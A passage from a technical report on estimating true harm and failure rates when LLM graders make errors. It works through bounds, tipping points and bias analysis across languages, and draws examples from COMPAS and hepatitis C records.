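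Ameur and colleagues simulated an increase in the errors that graders share. The average error of the three-grader panel's estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while an estimate that used human labels for a random 10% of cases stayed within about one point. They recommend random human labels as the default, with the panel as an additional check. That seems right for comparisons between groups, because the graders may share an error that affects only one group.

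### Limits on the true rate

An evaluator with no trusted labels in a group may still be willing to assume that the grader meets some minimum standard. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows from a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity:

lowest true rate = (judged rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

highest true rate = judged rate / minimum sensitivity

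The rate is lowest if the grader catches all harmful responses and raises as many false alarms as the assumption allows. It is highest if the grader raises no false alarms and misses as many harmful responses as the assumption allows.

In the running example, the judged harm rate in the second language is 24.5%. If sensitivity is at least 0.70 and specificity at least 0.90, the true rate is between 16.1% and 35.0%. If the English rate is known to be 20%, the second language's rate could be anywhere from 3.9 points lower to 15.0 points higher. Raising the minimum specificity to 0.95 raises the lowest possible true rate to 20.5%. The second language's rate is then higher than the English rate, though perhaps by only half a point.

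Without such minimum standards, adding graders doesn't help. If their errors can be related in any way, any true rate from 0% to 100% fits any pattern of labels. Assuming only that harmful responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones is too weak, because random labels would satisfy that too. With minimum standards, recording which grader gave each label helps. In an example with three models labelling toxic text, this roughly halved the range of possible true rates compared with only counting votes.

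Sometimes the evaluator has trusted labels for some kinds of response but not others. Ameur and colleagues give a simulated example in which no labels cover 20% of an agent's task records. Successes in the other 80% make up 44.5% of all records. The overall success rate is therefore between 44.5%, if every uncovered task failed, and 64.5%, if every one succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the grader's error rates on short records to all records gave an estimate of 43.1%, below the possible range.

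### Tipping points

Instead of assuming minimum standards, the evaluator can calculate which error rates would make the gap disappear. This is a tipping-point analysis. In the running example, the gap is zero if the true rate in the second language is 20%, the same as in English. The judged rate of 24.5% then has to equal 20% × sensitivity + 80% × false-alarm rate. Several pairs of values satisfy this:

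| Specificity in the second language | Sensitivity that makes the gap zero |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 0.92 | 0.905 |
| 0.90 | 0.825 |
| 0.88 | 0.745 |

At each specificity, the second language is more harmful than English if sensitivity is below the value in the table, and less harmful if it is above. If specificity is above about 0.944, no sensitivity makes the gap zero.

A report could say, "The harm rate is higher in the second language unless the grader raises more false alarms there than in English. If sensitivity is 0.90, as in English, the gap would disappear if specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.92." Readers can then judge whether such a fall is plausible. In this example it is plausible, so the sign of the gap is uncertain without labels from the second language. The report should also repeat the calculation at both ends of the judged rate's confidence interval. At the lower end,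 21.8%, the gap would be zero with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.89, which are almost the same as the English values.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this idea to COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides used new arrests as the reference label. If police are less likely to arrest white reoffenders than Black ones, this label has differential error.

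Fogliato and colleagues asked how many white defendants must have reoffended without being arrested for the conclusions to change. For simplicity, they assumed that nobody was wrongly arrested and that arrests captured all reoffending by Black defendants. In one statistical test, calibration could fail if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, depending on their scores, and might fail at 7% whatever their scores.

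A separate test of each of the ten score levels was even more fragile. Twenty undetected reoffenders could break calibration if all were at level 8, where the two groups' arrest rates already differed most. This is a worst case, but when the researchers allowed at most about a tenth of reoffending to go undetected at any level, 30 people were still enough.

They also considered a case in which 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, which would make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. For most ways of dividing these undetected reoffenders between high and low scores, the score's error rates differed more between the groups than they did when measured from arrests.

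Undetected reoffending could also explain an apparent disparity. The researchers used data from Pennsylvania to build a risk score that overestimated arrests among white offenders relative to Black offenders. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had avoided arrest, the score could have been calibrated to actual reoffending.

### Drawing error rates from plausible ranges

A tipping point doesn't show how the gap varies over all the error rates the evaluator considers plausible. Probabilistic bias analysis does, by repeating the correction many times with different error rates:

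1. Choose a plausible range for the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each group.
2. Draw one value of each at random and correct the judged rates.
3. Add random variation to allow for sampling error, and record the gap.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the running example, suppose every sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.90 and every specificity from 0.90 to 0.98 is equally plausible in the second language, and the English rate is known to be 20%. The median gap is then 6.8 points, and the middle 95% of results runs from about 0 to 16 points. In about 3% of the draws, the second language's rate is at or below the English rate. Sampling error widens the range by roughly two points at each end.

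That 3% depends on the chosen ranges, so it isn't a measured probability that the second language is safer. Ranges that seem wide can be too narrow. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three graders had sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of task records, but 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest. Evaluators should therefore choose the ranges before seeing the corrected gap, and explain where they came from.

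If the error rates in both groups are uncertain, the evaluator also has to decide whether to draw them separately. Using the same drawn pair of rates for both groups assumes that error is non-differential, while drawing each group's pair independently ignores that a grader that is unusually strict in one language is often strict in others.

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, used this method to compare rates of hepatitis C at an American health centre. The "grader" was a diagnosis code in the patient's record. Of 3,773 patients, 77 had the code, and a review of their records and new tests confirmed 47 infections. Among patients with the code, it was right for 38% of White patients and 66% of non-White patients.

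Based on the codes, non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have the infection. The bias analysis almost eliminated this apparent difference, giving a median ratio of 1.03 (range 0.59 to 1.86).

The ratio fell because of infections that the codes had missed. The difference between 38% and 66% can't explain the fall, because if the code is wrong more often for White patients, removing the false diagnoses lowers their rate more and increases the ratio, to about 3. Goldstein and colleagues estimated the missed infections from 341 patients without the code who had been tested after the centre began offering screening to everyone. Five were infected, and the published error rates imply that about two of them were White. Scaled up to the thousands of patients without a code, those few cases outweighed the false diagnoses. By a rough calculation, one fewer infected White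 patient would have left the corrected ratio at about 1.7.

Goldstein and colleagues multiplied the validation sample by 100 for this part of the analysis to have enough patients in each racial group, so the calculation treated five missed infections as 500. The method is a useful model, but the result is much less certain than the published range suggests. A grader evaluation can have the same weakness if it relies on a few harmful responses found among many unflagged ones.

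### Combining a few labels with limits on the grader's errors

If an evaluator has only a few trusted labels in each group, limiting the error rates considered can make the estimates less noisy. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate, the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate together. They choose the values that best explain both the small labelled sample and the much larger set with only grader labels, while keeping the error rates within chosen limits.

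The limits come from the labelled sample. For example, if the grader caught nine of 12 harmful responses, the method restricts its sensitivity to between about 0.57 and 0.85. This is a 75% credible interval, which assumes that all sensitivities were equally likely before the labels were seen. More labels narrow the interval.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a language model. The method reduced mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no limits. A version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence and set separate limits for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce.

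However, the limits can introduce some bias, because the true error rate may be outside them. The theoretical analysis, which covers the simpler case of fixed error rates, shows that more data doesn't remove this bias and that, when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate matters more than an error in the sensitivity.

The study estimated single failure rates, not gaps between groups. To compare groups, the evaluator should run the method separately in each one and set the limits from that group's own labels. Suppose the evaluator instead uses a limit from English, a sensitivity of at least 0.80, for the second language of the running example, where the true sensitivity is 0.70. With many unlabelled responses and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated harmful rate moves from 30% towards 26%, which shrinks the estimated gap by up to four points from its true value of 10 points.
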